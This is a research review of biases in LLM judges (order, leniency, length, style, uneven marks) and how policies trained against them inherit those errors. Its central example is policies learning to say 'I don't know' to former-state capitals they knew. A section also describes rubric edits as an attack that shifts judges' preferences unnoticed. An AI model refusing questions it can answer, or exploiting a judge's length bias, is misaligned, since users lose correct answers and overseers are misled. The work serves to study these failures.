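*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work on these biases. Surveys found that judges favour wordy answers, give too much weight to the order of the options and change their scores when the prompt is rephrased, and that using larger models doesn't remove these faults. Other work found that judges favour text written by language models. Self-preference is hard to separate from style bias because models write in similar ways. For instance, the untrained Qwen judge that overrated other models' bad critiques may have been responding to their fluent prose.

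### Verdicts that change with the order

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, audited thirteen judges without human labels. They collected 650 questions with six answers each. Each judge compared every pair of answers to a question twice, once in each order, and could call a tie. The order shouldn't affect the verdict, so they counted the pairs on which a judge's two verdicts differed.

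In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers, which is much closer to training, where one policy writes every answer in a group.

| Judge | Verdicts that don't match, answers by six models | Verdicts that don't match, answers by one model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% |
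| GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 57% |
| Graduate students | 15% | 33% |

The abstract groups GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as failing on nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but the detailed results give GPT-5-Chat the much higher figure shown here. The students' figures are not directly comparable with the models' because the researchers gave the two orders to different students, to stop people from remembering their first verdict. The 33 per cent therefore measures disagreement between people, while a model's figure measures how often the same model changes its verdict when the order changes.

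The audit also counts contradictions that arise by chance. If a judge chooses A, a tie or B with probabilities a, b and c, whatever the order, two independent verdicts match with probability a² + b² + c², which is at least one third. A judge with no position bias can therefore contradict itself on at most two thirds of pairs. In a preliminary sample of 1,120 pairs, Llama-3-8B did so on 76 per cent, so the order must have influenced its verdicts. The judges in the table are all below the two-thirds limit, and chance explains an unknown part of their figures. Feng and colleagues found that the results barely changed with temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words. That suggests chance is not the main cause.

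Judges also give inconsistent verdicts across pairs, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Feng and colleagues counted how many of the 30 verdicts on each question would have to change to make the ranking consistent. On the hard version, about 4 verdicts would have to change for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 9 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Most of the judges in the training runs described so far score one answer at a time, so the order of answers can't bias them. But the scores a judge gives answers separately often disagree with its verdict when it compares them directly. On the hard version, GPT-5-Chat's scores matched its pairwise verdicts 42 per cent of the time, the highest rate of any model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's matched 33 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from choosing at random between a win, a tie and a loss. Tied scores probably account for some of the mismatch.

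### Judges that avoid low marks

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, tested whether models can tell strong research ideas from weak ones. They took 120 recent management papers, thirty from each of four tiers of journal, and reduced each to a short pitch giving only the research question and its theoretical framing. Eleven leading models then sorted the pitches into the four tiers, labelled exceptional, strong, fair and limited. Six of the models never used "limited", and Claude Opus 4.6 rated 87 per cent of the pitches "strong". On average the models placed 31 per cent correctly, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

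GRPO cancels out a judge's generosity if the judge raises every mark by the same amount, but it can't recover distinctions that the judge never makes. If a judge gave 87 per cent of a policy's answers the same mark, at least 76 per cent of pairs would tie. In about a third of groups of eight answers, all eight would get that mark.

The standard in this test is open to question. All 120 ideas led to published papers, so a model that calls none of them "limited" is not obviously wrong. Gong and colleagues also asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to rate eight pitches each, and they placed 36 per cent correctly on average. Their agreement on exact tiers was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.05), though it was 0.31 on a measure that gives credit for near misses. The test is clear evidence that the models crowd their marks together, but weaker evidence that those marks are too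 high.

Giving a judge the experts' own marking criteria doesn't ensure that it marks as they do. Karp and colleagues entered three models in the 2025 exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The official examining committee marked the judgments that the models drafted for the written part, and none reached the pass mark. The researchers also had GPT-4o mark written answers using eight criteria taken from the committee's documents, with 30 points for the use of legal provisions, 30 for factual analysis and only 10 in total for language, clarity and general style. GPT-4o's marks often diverged from the committee's. The written work of three models in one exam is too little evidence to tell whether GPT-4o generally marks higher or lower than the committee.

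### What training on labels removes and what it adds

Fine-tuning usually makes a judge's verdicts more consistent. Feng and colleagues compared six fine-tuned judges with the models they were built from. On the hard version, five of the six gave contradictory verdicts on 21 to 35 per cent fewer pairs. For one of them, the rate fell from 82 to 53 per cent of pairs. The exception was the 3-billion-parameter version of JudgeLRM, which Chen and colleagues trained on GPT-4's scores. Its rate rose from 69 to 76 per cent, and Feng and colleagues suspect that the small model learned flaws in its training data.

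Training also gets judges to use the whole scale. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 4,479 other management pitches, each labelled with its journal's tier, and the models placed 55 to 59 per cent of the test pitches in the correct tier. Across eight social sciences, the best fine-tuned model in each field recognised 69 per cent of the lowest-tier pitches, compared with 3 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These judges were trained on publication records, so the result does not show what training on the gatekeepers' own ratings would have achieved. After training on an expert's ratings, the conceptual reasoning judge also stopped giving very high marks to nearly worthless critiques.

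Labels can add biases too. A model that Gong and colleagues trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 assigned the "exceptional" tier about 50% too often when it rated papers from 2025. They think this happened because journals had become more selective. A judge trained on old expert ratings could keep applying an outdated standard.

A trained judge can also come to depend on how an idea is presented. When Gong and colleagues shortened the test pitches to brief statements of the idea, the accuracy of their fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5 to 33.3 per cent, close to its level before training. The larger GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0 to 49.2 per cent. The small model had evidently been relying on features of the full pitch that the short version left out.

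A judge trained mainly on one person's ratings can also pick up that person's habits. If the rater consistently marked down arguments based on invented cases, for example, a judge that copied the habit would score as more accurate when tested on the same rater's held-out ratings.

### Tracing a judge's errors into the policy

The audits above examine judges in isolation. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) trained policies on many sources of reward and checked which errors in the reward reappeared on new questions. The study covers 814 training runs with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

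The policy is given a short factual question and either answers in a few words or replies "I don't know". An accepted answer earns a reward of 1, a rejected one earns 0, and "I don't know" earns 0.5, so answering has the higher expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above half. Each run used GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The researchers then tested the policy on about 750 other questions.

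The rewards came from an answer key, five open judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters, Claude Sonnet 5.5, or a judge given the correct answer. The five open judges were given only the question and the answer to be graded, and returned a probability that it was correct. Yue and Vance also built artificial graders whose errors they placed by hand.

A judge of this kind accepts an answer if the probability is above some threshold. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the four judges that Yue and Vance studied most closely accepted 62 to 87 per cent of the untrained policies' answers to one set of questions, including 18 to 55 per cent of the wrong ones. GRPO can't cancel this leniency, because it raises the average reward for answering while the reward for "I don't know" stays at 0.5. Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions after training on the Qwen judge at this threshold, compared with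 11 after training on the answer key. So the researchers raised each judge's threshold until the judge accepted only 50 per cent, or only 35 per cent, of the untrained policy's answers.

### Errors about single answers stay with their questions

When a judge wrongly accepted an answer, the policy learned to give that answer, but only to that question. On training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than the other judges did, compared with 3 points on new questions.

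The clearest example is an artificial grader that used a scrambling function called a hash to accept a fixed 35 per cent of possible wrong answers, so its errors followed no pattern that a policy could learn. After training, it accepted 83 to 85 per cent of its policy's wrong answers on training questions but 35 to 36 per cent on new questions, the same as without training.

The trained policies also learned little of a judge's correct knowledge about single answers. Yue and Vance compared them with a simple rule in which the untrained model writes 32 answers to each question and says "I don't know" to the questions where its answers agree least. The rule abstained exactly as often as the trained policy did. On a scale from 0 to 100, policies trained on the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule on average. Those trained on Sonnet's verdicts scored 0.3 points above it, and those trained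 on the judge that saw the correct answer scored 1.0 points above it. Training mostly taught the policy to act on its own uncertainty without sampling 32 times, and the grader's knowledge corrected only about one answer in a hundred.

An error spread when the policy could recognise what set it off. Yue and Vance measured this by dividing an error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions:

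| What decided the wrong reward | Share of the effect that reached new questions |
|---|---|
| A hash of the question and answer | 0.01 |
| Membership of a random half of the questions of each type | 0.04 |
| One judge accepting a wrong answer that other judges rejected | 0.09 |
| A strict judge rejecting a right answer | 0.17 to 0.27 |
| The length of the answer | 0.67 |
| The type of question | 0.77 to 0.87 |

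Of the biases listed at the start of this section, the researchers tested only leniency and length directly in a policy. They had one grader accept wrong answers of five words or more 80 per cent of the time, and in all eight runs the policy also gave long answers to new questions. A real judge had a similar effect. Llama trained on the OLMo judge's scores began answering one set of questions in full sentences, which made its answers about twice as long. The change helped in this case, since about a third of the answers that had been wrong were now right.

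The policy can't inherit position bias in the same way, because it has no information about where its answer will appear in the judge's prompt. Position bias acts as noise in training, provided that the developer doesn't always put the same kind of answer first. Style bias and self-preference depend on features of the text that the policy controls, so the policy should inherit them as it did length bias, although Yue and Vance did not test them separately.

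### Twelve answers about capitals

Yue and Vance noticed that strict judges often rejected correct answers about the capitals of countries that no longer exist. They then asked the policies for the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in the training questions. Before training, Llama correctly named the capitals of 187 former states and all 65 present-day ones.

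Seventeen of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state, and Llama answered twelve of them correctly. The Qwen judge, at its strictest setting, rejected eleven of the twelve, although it often rated such answers as very likely to be right. For instance, it gave "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic a probability of 0.96, below the 0.98 threshold for that setting. After training on this judge, Llama answered "I don't know" to 98 per cent of the 187 former-state capitals it had known, but still answered nearly all the questions about present-day capitals.

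To test whether those few rejections were the cause, Yue and Vance built a grader without a judge. It copied the Mistral judge's rejections on the training questions, except that the researchers set its verdicts on the twelve correct answers by hand. Each figure below is the average of two runs:

| Correct former-state answers rejected in training | Llama refuses, of the capitals it knew | Qwen refuses, of the capitals it knew |
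|---|---|---|
| None of the 12 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| All 12 | 97% | 76% |

This grader was so strict that the policies refused some of the capitals even when it rejected none of the twelve answers. The researchers therefore repeated the test with Llama and a milder grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key. Llama refused 5 per cent of the former-state capitals it knew when the grader accepted all twelve answers, and 90 per cent when the grader rejected them all. The two versions of the milder grader differed on only 12 of the 750 training questions, and each of the three runs with rejections lost more than any of the three without.

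Policies trained on the four strict judges could still name most of the former-state capitals they had been refusing to give. When the words "I don't know" were blocked, the Llama policies gave the correct answer for 95 per cent of these capitals and the Qwen policies for 90 per cent.

### How the policy went further than its judge

The judges were stricter about former states than present-day ones, and Llama turned this tendency into something close to a rule of refusing questions about former states. The OLMo judge, at its strictest, rejected 84 per cent of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46 per cent of those about present-day ones. Llama trained on that judge refused 89 per cent of questions about former states and 5 per cent of those about present-day ones. Across the four judges, Llama refused to give between 62 and 95 per cent of the former-state capitals that the judge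 it was trained on would have accepted.

The same exaggeration can also shrink a judge's bias. At the milder setting, the OLMo judge rejected 44 per cent of Llama's former-state answers, but the trained policy refused only 7 per cent. Qwen exaggerated less. At the strictest setting, it usually refused fewer former-state capitals than its judge rejected, though it still refused 31 to 58 per cent of the ones its judge would have accepted.

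The reward may be one reason. The policy has no access to the judge's score for an answer about a new state, so it has to rely on how similar answers scored before. If the judge accepts only one of the seventeen former-state answers, answering earns about 0.06 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.5. Even if the judge rejects just four of the twelve correct answers, the average falls to eight out of seventeen, or 0.47, which is below 0.5. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and Vance found that a simple rule based on expected reward did not predict the differences between judges.

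### Why the usual measures and a panel of judges missed the loss

Yue and Vance compared policies trained on strict judges with policies trained on the answer key with random rejections added, matched so that both refused equally often. The policies trained on judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, and the others refused 26.6. The judges had changed which questions the policies refused but not how many, so a developer who monitored only accuracy and the number of refusals would probably not have noticed the change.

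Llama knew only eleven former-state capitals in the ordinary 750-question test, so refusing all eleven would affect 1.5 per cent of the test. In the experiment with the milder grader, the policies refused 8 per cent of the test questions when the grader accepted the twelve answers and 6 per cent when it rejected them. The average reward, measured with the answer key, was 74.1 when the grader accepted the answers and 71.4 when it rejected them. That difference is no larger than the spread among the three runs with the answers accepted, which ranged from 72.0 to 75.4.

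A majority vote of five judges did not prevent the loss. The panel was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones. But at the same strictness as the single judges, it still rejected eleven of the twelve correct answers for one policy and ten for the other, and the policies refused to answer 85 per cent (Qwen) and 95 per cent (Llama) of the questions about former-state capitals. The judges came from different companies but often made the same mistakes, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the judges make. On the questions that included the capitals, when one of the four main judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76 to 88 per cent of the time.

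A less strict panel might do better. Yue and Vance found that a panel allowed to accept as many wrong answers as the single judges did at their middle setting would reject only two and four of the twelve, compared with four to eight for the single judges. They did not train a policy with this looser panel.

### How far the result extends

On 2,569 further questions, policies trained on strict judges also refused many questions of the form "In what country is X?". After this training, Llama refused 83 per cent of those it had reliably known, compared with 42 per cent after training with equally strict random rejections and 3 per cent after training on the answer key. However, the capital and country questions both come from a single collection, PopQA, and the researchers wrote the list of states after noticing the pattern in the judges' rejections.

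Each combination of judge and policy had two to six runs, and the results could vary widely. With the Qwen judge at its milder setting, Llama refused 42 per cent of the former-state capitals on average, with single runs ranging from 10 to 68 per cent. In three models smaller than the main two, the judges' rejections also spread to new questions, but more weakly. Without the penalty for drifting from the original model, 22 to 94 per cent of the policies' answers to new questions changed, and in two runs Llama's accuracy roughly halved. With a weaker penalty, errors about single answers might spread to other questions.

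The judges in this study were not trained on expert ratings. Such training might remove a judge's mistaken doubts in the experts' own field, or it might add the experts' doubts, and the study can't show which effect is larger.

Open-ended writing also differs from this task in that the policy can't reply "I don't know". Every answer to a prompt therefore deals with the same topic, so GRPO cancels any low marks the judge gives to the whole topic. It doesn't cancel low marks for a particular kind of answer, because answers to the same prompt can differ in kind. A judge that undervalued thought experiments would therefore push a philosophy policy away from using them on any topic. Yue and Vance tried to extend their study to harmful and harmless requests that a model might refuse, but the judges' errors did not cluster by category, so there was no category bias to test.

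### Changes to the rubric

Changing only a judge's instructions can also shift its preferences. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, found that small, natural-looking edits to a rubric can leave a judge's benchmark scores intact but move its preferences consistently in one direction on other material. Policies trained on the judge's verdicts pick up the shift. Checks on a limited sample can miss it, and combining several judges reduces it but doesn't remove it. A developer who revises a rubric during training should therefore test the new version on the kind of material the policy writes.

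### How well the remedies work

The standard correction for position bias is to have the judge compare each pair in both orders, then average the verdicts or treat a contradiction as a tie. This removes the advantage of appearing first but adds no information, so a judge that always picks the first answer produces only ties. Feng and colleagues' figures suggest that, when one model writes all the answers, even a good judge would lose a quarter of its comparisons to ties. Asking the judge to write one rubric per question and use it for every pair reduced contradictions by a further 16 per cent. Neither method would have helped with the capitals, since those judges scored each answer separately.

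Length control is more important for training, because a policy can easily change the length of its answers and Yue and Vance found that a preference for length spreads readily. Developers can compare answers only with others of similar length, or subtract from each score the part that length predicts. Both methods risk removing a justified preference, because longer answers are sometimes better, as they were when Llama learned from the OLMo judge. A safer correction would remove only the part of the judge's preference for length that exceeds the preference in experts' ratings. Neither Landesberg's test of a length correction nor any study in this section trained a policy both with and without length control.

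Recalibrating a judge's scores to human ratings with a single adjustment can't remove a bias between two answers to the same prompt, because it doesn't change which one scores higher. It can change how strict the judge is, which affected Yue and Vance's policies a great deal. Lenient settings rewarded wrong answers, and strict ones made the policies stop answering whole kinds of question. With the Qwen judge and Llama, no threshold the researchers tried avoided both problems, but other pairings came closer. At the milder setting, Llama trained on the OLMo judge gave 9 wrong answers per 100 new questions and refused to give 7 per cent of the former-state capitals it had known.

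Separate thresholds for each kind of question might do better. If an expert checked a sample of answers about the capitals of former states and found that nearly all those the judge scored around 0.96 were correct, a lower threshold for such questions would accept "Rome" without changing the threshold for others. Yue and Vance did not try this, but they found that better-informed graders avoided the problem. Policies refused none of the former-state capitals they had known when trained on verdicts from Sonnet or from the judge that saw the correct answers and used its usual threshold. When Yue and Vance made that second judge as strict as the others, the policies trained on it inherited its rejections too.

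A developer may not need a judge to teach a model when to say "I don't know". Yue and Vance also rewarded each policy for giving the answer that at least 20 of 32 samples drawn from it before training agreed on, and for abstaining when there was no such answer. On average, this came within 0.2 points of using the answer key, and the policies refused only 9 to 11 per cent of the questions about former-state capitals. One of the six combinations of policy and question set fell 3.4 points short because Qwen was overconfident on those questions. Choosing a suitable cut-off also required some correct answers. The method works only where it is possible to tell whether two answers are the same, so it can't be used for critiques or essays.

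Panels help less than their cost suggests. In Feng and colleagues' audit, three strong judges together contradicted themselves on 24.5 per cent of hard pairs, versus 25.0 per cent for the best one alone. Combining three weaker judges lowered the rate from 41.5 to 40.0 per cent. Having copies of one small model debate the answers raised it from 39 to 65 per cent. Before paying for a panel, a developer can measure how often its members reject the same correct answers. If they usually do, adding more of them won't help much.

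Expert spot checks are the most direct way to find a blind spot, provided that experts check each category separately. Only 17 of the 750 training questions concerned former states, so a random sample of 100 questions would contain two or three on average, and about one sample in twelve would contain none. Yue and Vance instead recommend taking answers that are probably right, such as those the untrained policy gives consistently, and counting how many the judge rejects in each category. In their runs, when a judge rejected two or fewer of the twelve correct former-state answers, the policy lost at most 12 per cent of that category. When the judge rejected seven or more, the policy lost 28 to 98 per cent.

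Categories that are too broad can hide a judge's bias. Among the ten kinds of question that Yue and Vance counted, questions about capitals had the lowest rejection rate, 18 per cent, because most of them concerned familiar countries. Yet on the 2,569 further questions, capitals showed the largest loss beyond what strictness alone would cause. The rejection rates were also a poor guide to the losses at the milder setting. An expert who looks for what the rejected answers have in common may find a group that isn't on any ready-made list of topics.

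For written arguments, useful categories might be types of objection or ways of supporting a claim. Rating ten answers in each of twenty categories would take 17 to 50 hours at the pace of LMCA's raters. At least two experts should do the rating, and neither should be the person whose ratings trained the judge, since that person would approve of habits the judge had copied from them. Yue and Vance advise repeating the breakdown by category after training the policy, because it can exaggerate a bias that looked minor in the judge.

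## Whether training against a judge narrows a model's views on contested questions

A judge's bias need not be an error that an expert could correct. Suppose a judge scores defences of utilitarianism slightly above defences of rival moral theories. Informed people hold all of these theories and no accepted method settles which is right, but a policy trained on the judge will defend utilitarianism more often than before. If the rival theories fade from its answers, training has narrowed its views. The argument that expert-trained judges will have this effect runs as follows:

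1. A handful of experts supply the ratings.
2. Where the experts disagree, the developers average their marks or use one expert's.
3. The judge learns to give each answer a single score, which carries no trace of the disagreement.
4. Training makes the policy give the highest-scoring view more often, even if its lead is small.
5. A great many people put their questions to the policy and receive that view.

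### From a few experts to one number

A judge can depend on the ratings of very few people. Cooper rated nearly all of LMCA herself, and she and her colleagues ranked models by how closely they matched her ratings. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), by other researchers, also uses this kind of standard. It reports how far models' ratings of 747 LMCA critiques are from those of a single reference rater. When that rater holds a minority view, a model that agrees with the other raters scores worse.

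Averaging several experts' ratings makes the judge's preference depend on how many experts hold each view, though it looks fairer. Suppose four experts rate two answers, one defending view A and the other view B. Three of them belong to a school that rates A 0.8 and B 0.4, and the fourth gives the reverse. The averages are 0.7 and 0.5, so the judge learns that A is better by 0.2. It would learn the same thing if all four experts had rated A 0.2 higher than B.

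### How training enlarges a small lead

Developers usually penalise a policy for drifting from the original model, and the strength of that penalty, β, decides how much variety survives. Take a policy whose answers to some prompt defend either A or B. Originally a share p₀ of them defend A. The judge gives every defence of A the score r_A and every defence of B the score r_B. If training changes the share to p, the quantity it tries to raise is the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the original model:

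$$F(p)=p\,r_A+(1-p)\,r_B-\beta\left[p\ln\frac{p}{p_0}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\right]$$

F is highest where its slope is zero, which gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

With more than two views the rule is the same: each view's final share is proportional to its original share times exp(r/β). If A and B start level and score 0.6 and 0.4, A ends with 73 per cent of the answers when β is 0.2 and 98 per cent when β is 0.05. The table gives A's final share for other leads, again from a level start:

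| A's lead in the judge's score | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 52% | 60% | 88% |
| 0.05 | 56% | 73% | 99% |
| 0.20 | 73% | 98% | almost 100% |

In the example of the four experts, 75 per cent of the panel preferred A, and at β = 0.05 the policy would defend A in 98 per cent of its answers. Training can also reverse the original model's leaning. If only 10 per cent of the original model's answers defend A, and A leads by 0.2, training raises that share to 86 per cent at the same β.

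In practice, defences of a view vary in quality, which also affects the outcome. Suppose every defence of A scores 0.5, while half the defences of B score 0.7 and half score 0.3. The two views have the same average score, yet B ends with 61 per cent of the answers at β = 0.2 and 96 per cent at β = 0.05, because the exponential raises the weight of high-scoring answers far more than it lowers the weight of low-scoring ones. Training therefore favours the view whose best defences score highest, whether those are the best arguments or text that the judge overrates.

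The formula describes where training would end if it ran to its optimum and could adjust the answers to each prompt separately. Developers often stop sooner, which leaves more variety. But a preference the model learns on one question can also change its answers to others, as happened when Llama extended its judge's doubts about a few capitals to former states in general.

### How judges treat questions that divide people

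A judge's slight preference for one view does no harm if such preferences are rare, so it matters how judges score competing answers to contested questions. The relevant studies used general-purpose models and reward models, and none tested a judge trained on experts' ratings.

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected about 900 questions with two defensible answers, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music and whether parallel universes exist. Where a dataset recorded people's answers, they kept only questions on which no more than 70 per cent agreed. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, first answered the questions themselves and could reply "debatable" or something similar. Each model then judged two short arguments, one for each side, written by another copy of the same model. In one version the judge compared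 the arguments and could declare a tie. In another it scored each argument separately from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted equal scores as neutral.

All five models took sides more often when they compared the arguments than when they answered the question. They often reasoned like utilitarians about moral dilemmas and tended to favor "no" on scientific questions with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary infections.

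Results were more mixed when the models scored each argument separately, the format that GRPO usually needs. On controversial, subjective and scientifically open questions, they favoured one side more often when scoring than when answering. On ambiguous questions about language, they did so less often, and on moral dilemmas and social norms, whether they did so more or less often depended on the model. The judges often gave two well-made arguments the same mark, so their marks evidently depended partly on quality rather than on the side taken.

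Some of those ties may come from the coarse scale. A judge with finer scores, such as the conceptual reasoning judge, almost never gives two answers the same score. On a contested question, even a slight preference in such a judge would give one side a higher score, and at β = 0.01 a lead of 0.02 is enough for that side to get 88 per cent of the answers.

Radharapu and colleagues also compared the judges with people on moral dilemmas, questions of causation and ambiguous language, for which they had the spread of human answers. The judges with the most consistent verdicts matched that spread worst, even though developers normally value consistency in a judge. Choosing questions on which people split made this result almost inevitable. If 55 people in 100 answer yes, a judge that always picks yes misrepresents the other 45.

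Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 31,250 human annotations of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people rating each answer or comparing each pair, and tested judges against them. Language models, reward models and model judges all matched human ratings less well when annotators disagreed about answers of similar overall quality. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to training methods that assume a single, shared notion of quality. This fits the argument that training against a judge narrows a model's views, but part of the effect may be unavoidable, because when 25 people's average ratings of two answers are nearly equal, there is little difference for any judge to match.

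### Where lawyers disagree, models do too

The closest evidence from specialists comes from law. For *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three annotators trained in law and jurisprudence read 220 opinions from 110 US Supreme Court cases, each with one opinion of the Court and one dissent. They placed each opinion on fourteen dimensions, such as whether its author follows the text of a law or its purpose, and could answer "hard to say". Ten recent models then did the same task.

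The models agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, and both found the same dimensions difficult:

| Dimension | Annotators with each other | Models with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| The five on which annotators agreed most | 76.4% to 81.2% | 75.3% to 78.9% |
| Limited government or active government | 53.3% | 53.7% |
| Equal treatment or more equal outcomes | 50.8% | 48.2% |

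Models' agreement with people was among the lowest on the questions where people disagreed most. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since no single answer can match three annotators who gave different ones, but that doesn't explain all of it. On the question about equality, a model that always gave the majority answer, where there was one, would have agreed with the annotators between 67 and 75 per cent of the time. The models agreed 48.2 per cent of the time, so they behaved like a fourth annotator with separate opinions rather than a summary of the other three. Using such a model as the judge would train the policy on one more opinion.

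The models' answers did reflect how hard the questions were. All ten models chose "hard to say" more often when the annotators had split two to one than when they were unanimous, and more often still when all three had answered differently. For seven of the ten, the most common mismatch was the model choosing "hard to say" where a person had taken a side. A single numerical score would discard this information, because the judge could not answer "hard to say".

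### Ambiguity collapse

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, use the term "ambiguity collapse" for what happens when a judge settles such a question alone. It occurs when a model is given a term with several legitimate interpretations and returns one of them, bypassing the discussion in which people would normally argue over the meaning. The term may have separate meanings, such as "harmful", which can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, or one meaning with no sharp boundary, such as "tall".

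One of their cases is *Snell*, a US insurance dispute that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked a language model about the word's ordinary meaning, and it replied without qualification that the installation can count. Models gave the opposite answer when prompted differently. A court would have set out the competing definitions and defended its choice in public, where others could criticise it or appeal.

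OpenAI has proposed a method for detecting political bias in ChatGPT in which a judge applies a detailed rubric, with terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage". People from different political traditions understand those terms differently, so the judge has to choose an interpretation before it can give a mark. Defining the terms helps clarify which meaning is intended, but someone still has to decide the borderline cases.

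A judge that always interprets "legitimate viewpoint" the same way narrows a model's views over a training run, because it passes on that interpretation through thousands of scores. Nobody can tell from the scores that the judge made a choice. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore think that agreement among judges can be more worrying than disagreement. They discuss an experiment by He and colleagues in which several judge models applied Anthropic's constitutional rules to the same scenarios and disagreed about what counts as "humanity's benefit" in 85 per cent of them. While He and colleagues wanted to rewrite the rules until the models agreed, Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that agreement would only hide the fact that there are several reasonable moral positions.

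Their paper is a conceptual analysis with examples and contains no new measurements. They also accept that a model often has to pick one interpretation to be useful.

### Measuring variety in finished models

The best-known measurements of sameness in language models compare what the models write. Jiang and colleagues put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, with word choice set to be fairly random. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computed the similarity between pairs of answers, where 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction. In 79 per cent of the combinations of model and request, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most of the 25 models in the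 main analysis wrote that time is a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how much this proves. Jiang and colleagues' reference point was the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, about 0.1 to 0.2, which they describe as a guide to the scale and not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". Half of those pairs had a similarity above about 0.7, and 20 to 32 per cent exceeded 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, which used a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8. So the models do repeat themselves, but the share of pairs above 0.8 is two to three times the proper baseline, which is much less striking than the original comparison.

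Schaeffer and colleagues took the more informative approach of counting ideas directly, using a model to label what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5 per cent of 750 new answers from 15 models, and in 90.2 per cent of 2,150 of the original study's answers. The rest used many different images, each rare. We don't know whether people's answers would be more varied. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, and when Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from online workers, they suspected that language models had written most of them. Their critique doesn't address Jiang and colleagues' finding about judges.

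Both studies compare finished models, so neither can show whether preference training caused the repetition. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination with model-written text as possible reasons the models are similar. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite earlier research in which alignment training gave models political leanings that differ from the spread of views in the population. This is evidence that training shifts a model's opinions, which it could do without narrowing their range.

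The clearest sign of narrowing in training runs with a scoring model is the mode collapse in Ye and Benton's direct training, but those policies wrote stories and research plans for a model expert. The obvious way to look for an effect on philosophical positions would be to train a policy against the conceptual reasoning judge.

A suitable test would be simple. Before and after training, a developer could sample 50 answers to each of a set of contested questions, label the position each answer defends, and calculate the effective number of positions. Schaeffer and colleagues use this statistic for metaphors:

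$$N=\exp\Big(-\sum_i s_i\ln s_i\Big)$$

where s_i is the share of answers that take position i. Two equally common positions give 2. The 73 to 27 split from the worked example gives 1.8, and the 98 to 2 split gives 1.1. The statistic should be accompanied by the share of the commonest position, since a low number doesn't reveal which position has won.

### Whether users would notice

People also choose one meaning for a contested term all the time, and they rarely represent every view. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons why this matters more when a language model does it. Very many people put a wide range of questions to the same model. They often treat its confident prose as the final answer, whereas they might argue with a friend. And a model's choice has no procedure comparable to those of courts and professional bodies, which publish their reasons and allow appeals.

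These are reasons to expect an effect, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't measure one. Its size would depend on what else users read and on whether different developers' models lean the same way. Jiang and colleagues' comparison between models suggests that switching to a rival product would bring less variety than one might hope, though the same doubts about the baseline apply. If several developers fitted judges to the same few experts, that would be another reason to expect their models to converge.

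### Narrowing that improves a model

Narrowing the range of a model's answers can improve them. If a policy sometimes blames the wrong premise in the argument about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, a good judge should eliminate that critique. The exponential that suppresses a minority view suppresses a mistake in the same way, so counting positions doesn't distinguish the two. Disagreement among experts doesn't prove that a question is contested either, since LMCA's raters resolved most of their wide differences through discussion.

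Deciding which questions deserve a range of answers is hard. Radharapu and colleagues included "Were Adam and Eve real historical figures?" in their benchmark, and they acknowledge that people disagree about whether such a question is open. They also note that a developer may want a model to take a side where opinion is divided, for instance to match the law in its users' country. A measurement of narrowing is therefore useful only if experts with different views then review the positions that disappeared and say which ones an informed person could still defend.

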